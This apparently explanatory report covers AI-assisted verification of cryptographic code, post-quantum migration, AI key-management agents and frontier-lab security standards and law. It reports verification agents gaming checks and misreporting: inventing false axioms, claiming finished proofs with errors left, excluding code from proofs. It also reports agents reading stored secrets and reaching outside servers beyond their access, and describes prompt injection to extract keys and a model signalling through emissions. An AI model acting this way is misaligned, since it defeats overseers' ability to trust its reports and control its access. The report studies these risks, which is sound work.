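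Verifying one layer of ML-KEM originally took about six months. An agent can now specify, write and verify a whole additional algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review. The verification tools also improved, so the speedup is not due to AI alone.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports an even faster result, in which a system called CryptoProver verified Curve25519-dalek, an elliptic-curve library used by the messaging app Signal, in 11.4 hours for $467. An earlier effort took three people five months. The two times are not directly comparable, because people had already given CryptoProver the main specifications, a library of trusted facts and the order of the proofs.

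*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) estimates that agents cut the human time needed for this kind of work by a factor of 20 to 40. The estimate is based on one comparison, in which about six hours of supervision replaced about six weeks of work by a junior developer. Most of the paper's proofs for post-quantum methods cover only errors such as numerical overflow and reading outside the allotted memory, and do not show that the program computes the right answer.

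### Agents that fake their proofs

An early version of CryptoProver reported that it had proved 97.1 percent of Curve25519-dalek. An audit found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented. The checker accepts axioms without proof, and ten of these were false. One amounted to the claim that any string of bytes is the correct encoding of any point on the curve. Another five proofs had caused proofs elsewhere in the library to fail.

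The agent's instructions had forbidden both, but no automatic check enforced this. The agent never broke the one rule that was automatically checked, a ban on changing the specification. Sun and colleagues then added checks that reject new axioms and damage to other parts of the library. When they ran the same model again from scratch, it proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45. Without CryptoProver's tools and checks, another agent spent $1,117 and claimed to have finished while seven errors remained. It had also tried 38 times to search the project's history, where the original proof might have been.

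Philipp saw similar behaviour. An agent that could not prove some facts told the prover to assume them, then reported success. After a new rule banned this, the agent excluded pieces of code from the proof instead. A proof is therefore trustworthy only if someone, or an automatic check outside the agent's control, confirms that the agent proved the original statement from the original assumptions.

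### What a valid proof leaves out

The specification itself may be wrong or incomplete. In Philipp's SSH program, which creates secure connections between computers, the agent had swapped two of the inputs used to calculate the keys. Every proof passed because none covered the order of the inputs. The mistake became apparent only when the program could not exchange encrypted messages with OpenSSH, which was written independently. *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026) describes another case, in which an agent wrote a protocol where two people calculated a key from both of their secret strings, although neither had the other's. Human reviewers caught the error.

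A library may also mix verified and unverified code. Kobeissi (2026) found 13 vulnerabilities in two libraries that used formal verification, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs.

Even a correct proof may describe a slightly different program from the one that runs. Many provers work on a mathematical translation of the code, and Symbolic Software (2026), Kobeissi's firm, reports three kinds of error in one translation tool, hax. The compiler, which turns the code into instructions for the chip, can also introduce errors. Still, verification seems to help in practice. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* acknowledges several bugs in HACL*, a verified library, over nine years of use, which is a good record for about 135,000 lines of cryptographic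 code.

These proofs also don't cover side channels. A program can give the right answer but take slightly longer for some keys than for others, which may reveal the key to someone timing it. Ho and colleagues use separate tests to look for such leaks, as does Philipp.

A proof about code also cannot protect a method with weak mathematics. A perfectly verified HAWK program would have been just as vulnerable to Mythos Preview's attack. Cryptographers also write proofs that anyone who broke a method could solve a problem believed to be hard. If somebody finds an efficient way to solve that problem, the proof is still valid but the method can no longer be considered safe.

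AI could also help with these proofs about methods, but the available measurements are old. *CrypFormBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on specialised languages for analysing cryptographic schemes. The best, Claude 3.5, scored 48.7 out of 100, but it is several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

### AI agents that manage keys

According to Otto, the NSA's December advice on migration is that organisations should list the public-key methods they use, modernise the systems that manage keys, decide what to do about equipment they cannot update, and move to version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic.

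An AI agent could help make the list by reading source code and settings. Ordinary scanners can find calls to well-known libraries, but a model might also find encryption that an employee wrote by hand, or a key pasted into a script. It could then draft replacement code and test it. Another agent might watch for misuse, such as a server requesting the keys to a model it does not run. These suggestions are reasonable, but there is much less public evidence about them than about AI-written proofs.

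AI has less to offer in key rotation, which means replacing keys regularly or after a leak. The steps are fixed, so an ordinary program can carry them out more predictably than an agent. A mistake such as deleting an old key too early could make an encrypted weight file permanently unreadable. Ryan (2026) warns in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that people who already use the lattice standards are more likely to expose their data by rushing to change keys than by leaving them alone.

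An agent with access to keys is also a target. An attacker might hide instructions in an error log or a settings file to get the agent to send out a key. Keys are small enough to get past an upload limit. Agents can also misuse keys without an attacker's help, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they read 956 stored secrets. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission rules for AI agents third in importance, one place above confidential computing.

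A good precaution is to keep the keys in a separate hardware device that uses them on request but never reveals them. A manipulated agent could then use the device to sign a malicious file but could not steal the key. Since one bad signature may be enough for an attack, a person should still approve important signatures and deletions. An agent that only inventories the keys needs to know each key's type, age and location but does not need to use the keys.

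### What protects a model

A company that stores and serves a model typically relies on four kinds of cryptographic protection. The replacements in this table come from the NSA's list of approved post-quantum methods, as presented by Stern (2026). The list has no separate entry for attestation, so the table gives the list's general signature method for it.

| Protection | Usual method | Replacement | What a break would expose |
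|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of the stored weights | AES-256 (symmetric) | None needed | The weights, to anyone with a copy of the encrypted file |
| Key exchange over the network | Elliptic curves (public-key), sometimes combined with ML-KEM | ML-KEM-1024 (lattice) | Weights, conversations and AES keys sent over the network |
| Signatures on weights and software | RSA or elliptic curves (public-key) | ML-DSA-87 (lattice), or LMS or XMSS (hash-based) for software | The servers, which would accept altered weights or malicious software |
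| Attestation of secure enclaves | Elliptic curves (public-key) | ML-DSA-87 (lattice) | The weights' key, which an ordinary machine could obtain by posing as an enclave |

AES is probably the safest of these methods because it has little mathematical structure to exploit. Cook (2026) says in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* that secure hashes also have little such structure, so hash-based signatures share this advantage.

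But AES protects the stored weights only if its key stays secret, and the key server sends that key over the network. An attacker who had copied the encrypted file and recorded the key's transfer could wait until the key exchange can be broken, then recover the AES key and decrypt the weights without breaking AES itself.

The new methods are also less independent than they appear in the table. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use similar lattices, so one discovery could weaken key exchange, signatures and attestation together. The Cryptography Incident Review Group therefore encourages hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics. For example, two machines can agree on one secret with elliptic curves and another with ML-KEM, then mix the two into a single key. An attacker has to break both methods to get the key.

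### Recorded traffic and the deadlines

Key exchange is the most urgent part to replace, because an attacker can record it now and break it later. In the earlier toy example of Diffie–Hellman, an eavesdropper saw the numbers 5, 23, 17 and 10. If a new method later reveals that one machine's secret was 7, the eavesdropper can raise 10 to the seventh power, divide by 23, and take the remainder, 14, which is the shared key that decrypts the recording. Switching to a stronger key exchange protects future traffic but not traffic already recorded.

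Forged signatures, by contrast, work only while machines still accept the old signature method. The main lasting risk is to equipment that can't be updated, which may keep accepting old signatures for years. Ryan says ML-KEM is more widely used than the new signature methods because of the risk to recorded traffic. Most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM, as do Signal and Apple's iMessage.

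The danger also depends on how long the data stays sensitive. A model's weights may be worth little after several years of AI progress, but a patient's conversation with a chatbot could still be embarrassing decades later.

Matishak and Martin report that President Trump's June executive order gives agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography, but requires them to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and signatures by 2031. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) supports this account, giving 2030 and 2031 as the deadlines for high-value assets. Otto instead writes that the federal deadline moved from 2035 to 2030. The White House document also announces a pilot migration, due to finish by the end of 2027.

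Companies have set earlier dates. Google plans to finish its migration in 2029. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI promise to finish theirs in the first half of 2027, and to migrate critical systems sooner. Both also joined six other large technology companies in urging everyone to migrate as soon as possible, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026).

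The statement does not list the systems it covers, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the two companies meet their deadline. Attestation may be especially difficult because chip makers control the keys and the signing method. For systems that cannot change yet, the NSA suggests larger versions of older methods, such as 3072-bit RSA. Larger keys help against gradual improvements in attacks, but would do little against a shortcut that needs barely more computation as keys get longer.

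### Who gains more

A model can test a signature scheme by searching for a way to calculate the private key from the public one. If it succeeds before anyone uses the scheme, the designers can lengthen the keys or withdraw the scheme. But once companies are signing their software with it, the same program can produce their private keys.

This makes it difficult to build safeguards that stop attackers without hindering designers. A filter could block requests about named, widely used methods, but an attacker could describe the mathematics without the name, or ask about an unused method with the same structure. A stricter filter would also block engineers checking whether their own systems are safe. Verification tools have a similar problem. When a proof fails, the prover sometimes gives an input that makes the program go wrong, which helps a defender fix the program and an attacker exploit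 it.

Goldwasser and Anthropic expect AI to make cryptography stronger overall. There is good reason to expect this for new methods. The search that exposed a weakness in HAWK cost far less than replacing a signature method in use around the world, and attackers gain almost nothing from breaking a method that nobody has adopted.

Defenders also have an advantage in code because they can prove that it is free of a whole class of bugs. When both sides only search for bugs, the attacker may find one that the defender missed, but a sound proof leaves no bugs of that class for even a better model to find. The attacker can still search the unverified code around the verified code, where Kobeissi found most of the vulnerabilities.

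The claim is much weaker for methods already in use. An attacker needs only one successful search, while defenders may need years to replace the method everywhere, and replacing it doesn't protect data that was recorded earlier. AI agents could narrow this gap if they made migrations much faster, but so far this part of the work has the least evidence. If a responsible company finds a weakness first, its warning helps only those who can change their systems before someone else finds it too.

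## Security standards, company practice and law

Security standards combine technical controls with rules for buildings and people, because encrypted links and proven code help little if a spy can join the staff or walk into the server room. The strictest proposal for AI is the draft SL5 standard, published by Thiergart and colleagues in March 2026. It is meant to defend against OC5, RAND's top class of attacker, which has 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion.

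### What the SL5 draft demands

The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025. Its technical group has about 100 members from AI companies, government and data centres. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the project also plans a roadmap and working prototypes. The task force's goal is that by 2028 or 2029, leading AI companies could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Buildings and chips take years to design, so this first version mostly covers measures that a company would have to start early.

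A company that uses its best model mainly for its own research can keep it off the internet and still profit from it. The SL5 network therefore has no connection to outside networks. In the network's weight enclaves, only software that staff have tested and signed may run, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Experiments that a model proposes run on other machines in the network.

Each weight enclave must fit in one building and have a limit on uploads from it. The wider network may connect several sites, but all traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices in a row. The devices must come from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

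The buildings follow the rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms holding their most sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form one unbroken barrier, normally without windows, and people enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Phones, cameras and all wireless devices stay outside. Computers also give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing, so the rooms need shielding and filtered power. Racks in the weight enclaves need a further shield to weaken signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their original power. Thiergart and colleagues also give an unusual reason for this shield, that an advanced model might vary the emissions to send messages out.

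The company assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels. Staff at all levels fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for government clearances, and the company rechecks staff every 13 to 18 months. Staff at level 3 and above must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at level 4 and above must also give notice of travel, and those at level 5 must accept restrictions on later employment. Only people at level 5 may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people must also approve important operations on the weights.

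A two-person rule helps less when more people can give approval. Suppose a state has a 5 percent chance of recruiting any particular employee. If only two employees can approve an export of the weights, the chance of recruiting both is 0.25 percent. If any two of ten employees can approve it, the chance of recruiting at least two is about 9 percent, and with 40 employees it is about 60 percent. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, on which the draft builds, suggests rotating these duties, which makes it harder for two recruits to collude.

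### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough for this threat, because it cannot see the records that a government can. They also do not know whether long-distance cables can be made safe against a leading state, even with two encryption devices. If they cannot, large transfers between sites would have to go on encrypted disks. They speculate that some kinds of training could work with one exchange of updates a day by disk. An update for a trillion weights would be about 2 terabytes, which is easy to carry, but training across connected machines normally exchanges updates far more often than once a day.

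An appendix notes that accelerators with the required security features may not be available in time. It adds that nobody has settled how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard, or how closely a company may monitor its employees under privacy law in California and Illinois.

The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues question whether this gives any meaningful assurance. This rule is probably the draft's weakest point. A security chief who refuses to certify a finished data centre would hold up work worth billions to the employer, which is a good reason to have someone else decide.

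The draft counts AI models that might copy themselves out or sabotage research as insiders, but it leaves measures aimed specifically at them to later versions. This is another gap, and it has become more serious since March. In July, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a package server connected to the internet. An SL5 network would have no such connection, so the draft's requirements would have blocked that route even without measures specific to AI models. They might not have stopped the agents from attacking OpenAI's own research systems.

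### What companies promise

AI companies' promises about security are mostly conditional. A company promises to take certain measures once its models reach some dangerous ability, and it usually judges for itself when they have.

In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised stronger security for models with "High" abilities. At the next threshold, "Critical", it promised to halt development until it had worked out what security would be adequate. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework cites RAND's security levels and recommends roughly SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. It adds that this security protects society only if other developers adopt it too.

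In its February 2025 framework, Meta promises to let only a few experts access its most dangerous models and to protect those models as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". The second condition lets Meta do less when security is expensive. In 2025, xAI aimed only to stop theft by motivated non-state attackers.

Chinese developers' promises are more general. Z.AI, then called Zhipu, was among the companies that agreed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed an industry pledge that covers the security of data and infrastructure. Several of these companies publish the weights of their best models, so they need to keep those weights secret only until release. They still need to prevent intruders from altering the weights or stealing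 their training methods.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is the most detailed public schedule. By January 2027, the company wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI systems search them for signs of spies, intruders or misbehaving models. By July 2027, it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements. The public version omits some details to avoid helping attackers, while employees and the board see the full version. Outsiders will therefore have to rely on Anthropic's own account of whether it has met the goal.

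### What companies say they have done

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security push that began in April, after Mythos Preview had made the company a more attractive target. Anthropic cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems holding weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and internal services must authenticate to one another.

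Anthropic has also tried parts of SL5. In May, it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments cut off from outside networks and run real work in them, mainly to test how much productivity it would lose. Anthropic says it did not focus on matching physical security, and it plans to run some inference in isolated environments soon. It also has a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a particular set of weights.

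According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Anthropic said in its August risk report that security for its most capable models was not good enough. It excluded sophisticated insiders and states using new zero-day attacks from the report's scope, and added that no leading developer meets that standard. Anthropic's admission about its own systems is more credible than most of what companies publish on the subject because it is against the company's interest, but Anthropic is less able to judge its competitors.

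Much of what is known about physical security and staff comes from the press. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation based on a person familiar with each company's plans. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divides its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta's Superintelligence Lab works in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited people from intelligence agencies to monitor its own staff. In a filing before its stock market listing, it warned investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that foreign states might pressure employees after they join.

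These measures resemble parts of the SL5 draft, but a turnstile is a long way from a shielded room where nobody may be alone.

### What outsiders estimate

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported security assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, as saying they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". A company at SL3 can probably stop criminals and ordinary insiders but not a capable state.

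The evidence for this rating is weaker than the headline suggests, because it comes from two unnamed people and Reuters could not verify the report. Faisal reports that Anthropic told the newspaper RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. An outsider can see a company's published policies, staff and past incidents, but not whether an engineer can still export a checkpoint. Still, the estimate agrees well with Anthropic's own account of which attackers it can and cannot keep out.

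None of the promises, company accounts or estimates above rests on a published independent audit against RAND's levels, which would be better evidence. Large software companies commonly hold certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, for which outside auditors check that a company follows its security procedures, but these audits do not test whether a state could steal a model.

### What the law requires

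| Rule | Status | What it asks for on weights |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published framework that explains how the company secures unreleased weights, which it then has to follow |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | A similar framework, after amendments that brought the law close to California's |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access |
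| EU AI Act | In force for large general-purpose models since August 2025 | Adequate protection for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, a way to show compliance with the Act | A stated list of attackers to defend against, and controls that match it |

The American state laws cover only the largest developers. California's strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each company chooses its own level of protection and must then follow what it has published, so a company that promises little on security can comply more easily than one that promises a lot. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, while a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

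Illinois seems to go further than California, which asks a company to describe its own safeguards. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* describes a direct duty in Illinois to adopt safeguards. How much this duty adds will depend on what regulators accept as a safeguard.

The EU's code is more detailed. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must plan for at least insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any other attackers they expect. The chapter's controls include encrypted weights, background checks on people who could access them, and regular outside reviews. These requirements roughly match SL3. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. All five are still subject to the Act itself, which allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

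The code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is sensible, since a thief gains little from an inferior model. But open models have been only months behind the best models on many tests, so a company's duty to protect any particular model may not last long.

The rules differ most on when a company must report a theft. Under California's SB 53, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and the company then has 15 days to report it. A spy who copies a model and uses it for research would probably not trigger a report. In New York, the deadline for incidents is 72 hours. The EU code calls for a first report within five days of discovering a serious security breach, including one in which weights leave the company, whether or not anyone is hurt. Anthropic's June policy proposal (2026)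 would also treat theft or malicious alteration of the weights as a critical incident in itself. This is a better rule, because the harm from a stolen model may come long after the theft, when it is too late to warn anyone.

### Official guidance and voluntary standards

The American government has no binding security standard for AI data centres. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security data centres that serve the military and intelligence agencies. The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson covers AI data centres more widely and is voluntary. It contains far less than the SL5 draft on defending against attacks by states, since it deals with reliability and everyday attacks as well as theft.

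Europe's standards body ETSI has published a baseline security standard for all AI systems. According to SC Magazine UK's *Benchmarking Standard for Securing AI Systems Released*, it expands 13 principles into 72 more specific ones that cover a system's whole life. It is useful for the thousands of firms that build on AI models, but it is meant to improve ordinary security practice rather than to protect the most valuable weights.

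Private companies are also writing standards. In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE proposed the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format that ties a model's weights to approved hardware. The format fits well with attestation, but *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that the public demonstration used made-up evidence instead of signed statements from real chips.

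### Whether a file in daily use can be kept from a state

Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. The physical attacks on confidential computing support that view, as does a state's ability to recruit staff or tamper with hardware on its way to the data centre.

The opposing argument is that a company only has to keep the whole weights file from leaving while the model is still valuable, even if some intruders get in. An upload limit can slow a transfer over the network, and guards have a good chance of noticing a person with a box of disks. A state would then have to complete a long and risky operation, perhaps several times, to keep up with new models.

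This argument is convincing for a model that a company uses only internally, but much weaker for a public chatbot, which has to send out far more data. An internal model also usually becomes a product a few months later. Once the company copies the weights to public servers, perhaps in rented data centres in several countries, a patient thief can try to steal them there. SL5 in its present form would therefore mostly protect a lead of a few months. That lead may be very valuable if the model is speeding up the company's own research, which is the situation the draft is meant for.

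The schedule is another difficulty. Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, at least a year before the task force's target for readiness.

### The cost in speed and openness

Anthropic's push in April gives some idea of the effort better security requires. About 150 product engineers moved to work on security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left model training for security and safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. According to Anthropic, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. That is a moderate effort for a company of its size, but the improvements still left state attackers out of scope.

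SL5 would be much more burdensome, and it would slow research every day. A researcher who wanted to try an idea on the weights would first have to get the code tested and signed. This would most affect researchers who study a model's internal calculations, because they need direct access to the weights and usually work through many small experiments. Very strict security against theft could therefore make a model harder to understand and hinder one of the few ways to look for backdoors.

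It could also exclude people. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, whom a private firm cannot easily vet. Outside evaluators would need clearance and an escort. Anthropic has promised to embed independent evaluators and give them deeper access than usual, and it would have to find a way to do so under those restrictions.

According to Mehta, Rosen accepts that isolating systems, controlling suppliers and restricting employees could slow development. A company that takes these measures alone may fall behind its competitors. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, says the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Requiring the same measures of every company in a country would remove much of the disadvantage between them. It would not remove the disadvantage against rivals abroad, but a country whose models are easy to steal does not keep its lead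 for long.

### Whether governments must help

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025) argues for a national effort to reach SL5. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) goes further and calls the security of leading AI companies a national security responsibility that the federal government should not leave to the companies as a business decision.

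The practical case for government help is strong. Intelligence agencies know which companies foreign spies are targeting and how, and Rosen wants AI companies to see the agencies' classified assessments. Governments can also check records that employers cannot. Thiergart and colleagues say that only governments and their contractors can use encryption devices that the NSA certifies to a higher standard and chip factories with special security approval.

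But government clearance does not always prevent insider breaches. Edward Snowden had clearance when he copied a large collection of NSA documents in 2013. An agency that vetted a company's staff and inspected its buildings would also gain a say over who works on AI and learn much about unreleased models, probably in secret. Sharing warnings about particular attackers would give the government much less influence and information than taking over the vetting, so it is a sensible place to start.

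### Weights or know-how

Even perfect security for the weights would not protect the methods used to produce them. In their July 2026 report for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a valuable method may fit into a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of someone's screen. Upload limits do not help protect methods that can be conveyed so briefly.

Their 44 routes of attack lead to five insight security levels, each of which adds to the one below:

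- The two lowest levels mostly extend ordinary company security and give people access only to what their work requires.
- Level 3 adds formal classification of secrets, separate compartments, divided networks, and checks on insiders and suppliers.
- Levels 4 and 5 add isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of this may need government support and years of preparation.

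Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say which ideas deserve protection, so a company has to weigh each idea's value and danger against the burden of keeping it secret. This is reasonable, because a company that tried to keep every idea at level 5 could hardly do research. A company might instead protect the few methods that give it most of its lead and let the rest circulate.

Weights are still the better thing to protect first. They are stored in known places, so a company can count the copies and control how they leave, and far more thieves could use them than could use a training method. For a rival state that can train its own leading models, however, the method may be worth more. The SL5 draft partly reflects this by counting research and software among the things to protect, but it lets a company choose less demanding rules for its buildings if it is worried mainly about weights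 and keys.

### How experts ranked the priorities

The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues in their July 2026 agenda for the field scored possible projects twice, for importance and for cost-effectiveness. The first six on each list were:

| Rank | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage | A public collection of AI security tools and guidance |
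| 2 | Sharing threat information and incident reports | Specifications for expert test attacks on AI systems |
| 3 | Permission rules for AI agents | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management for AI agents |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Studying how AI systems might attack their own infrastructure |
| 6 | Partnerships between government and companies | Sharing threat information and incident reports |

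Methods for auditing AI companies came seventh in importance, followed by tamper-proof hardware for weights, formal verification and risk management for agents.

A policy of deterrence came first, ahead of every technical defence. Deterrence means persuading a state that a theft is not worth the consequences, which appeals to people who doubt that any defence will hold. But it works only if the victim notices the theft and can prove who did it, which may be harder with model weights than with most stolen things.

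Among the top-ranked items, the expensive hardware projects appear only on the importance list. Written guidance, plans and testing seem to offer the best value, and companies could have them within months. But with just over 20 participants, a difference of one or two places in the rankings probably means nothing.

Some of the authors also stand to gain from the rankings. Three work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells test attacks and security assessments and helped design the interviews. Another co-founded a company that sells tools for supervising AI agents. Gekker and colleagues disclose these interests, and RAND asked its reviewers to look for bias in the method. The high rankings for testing, auditing and agent controls still warrant a little caution.

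Information sharing ranks high on both lists. The break-in at Hugging Face supports the experts' choice, because OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence for several days before anyone combined it.
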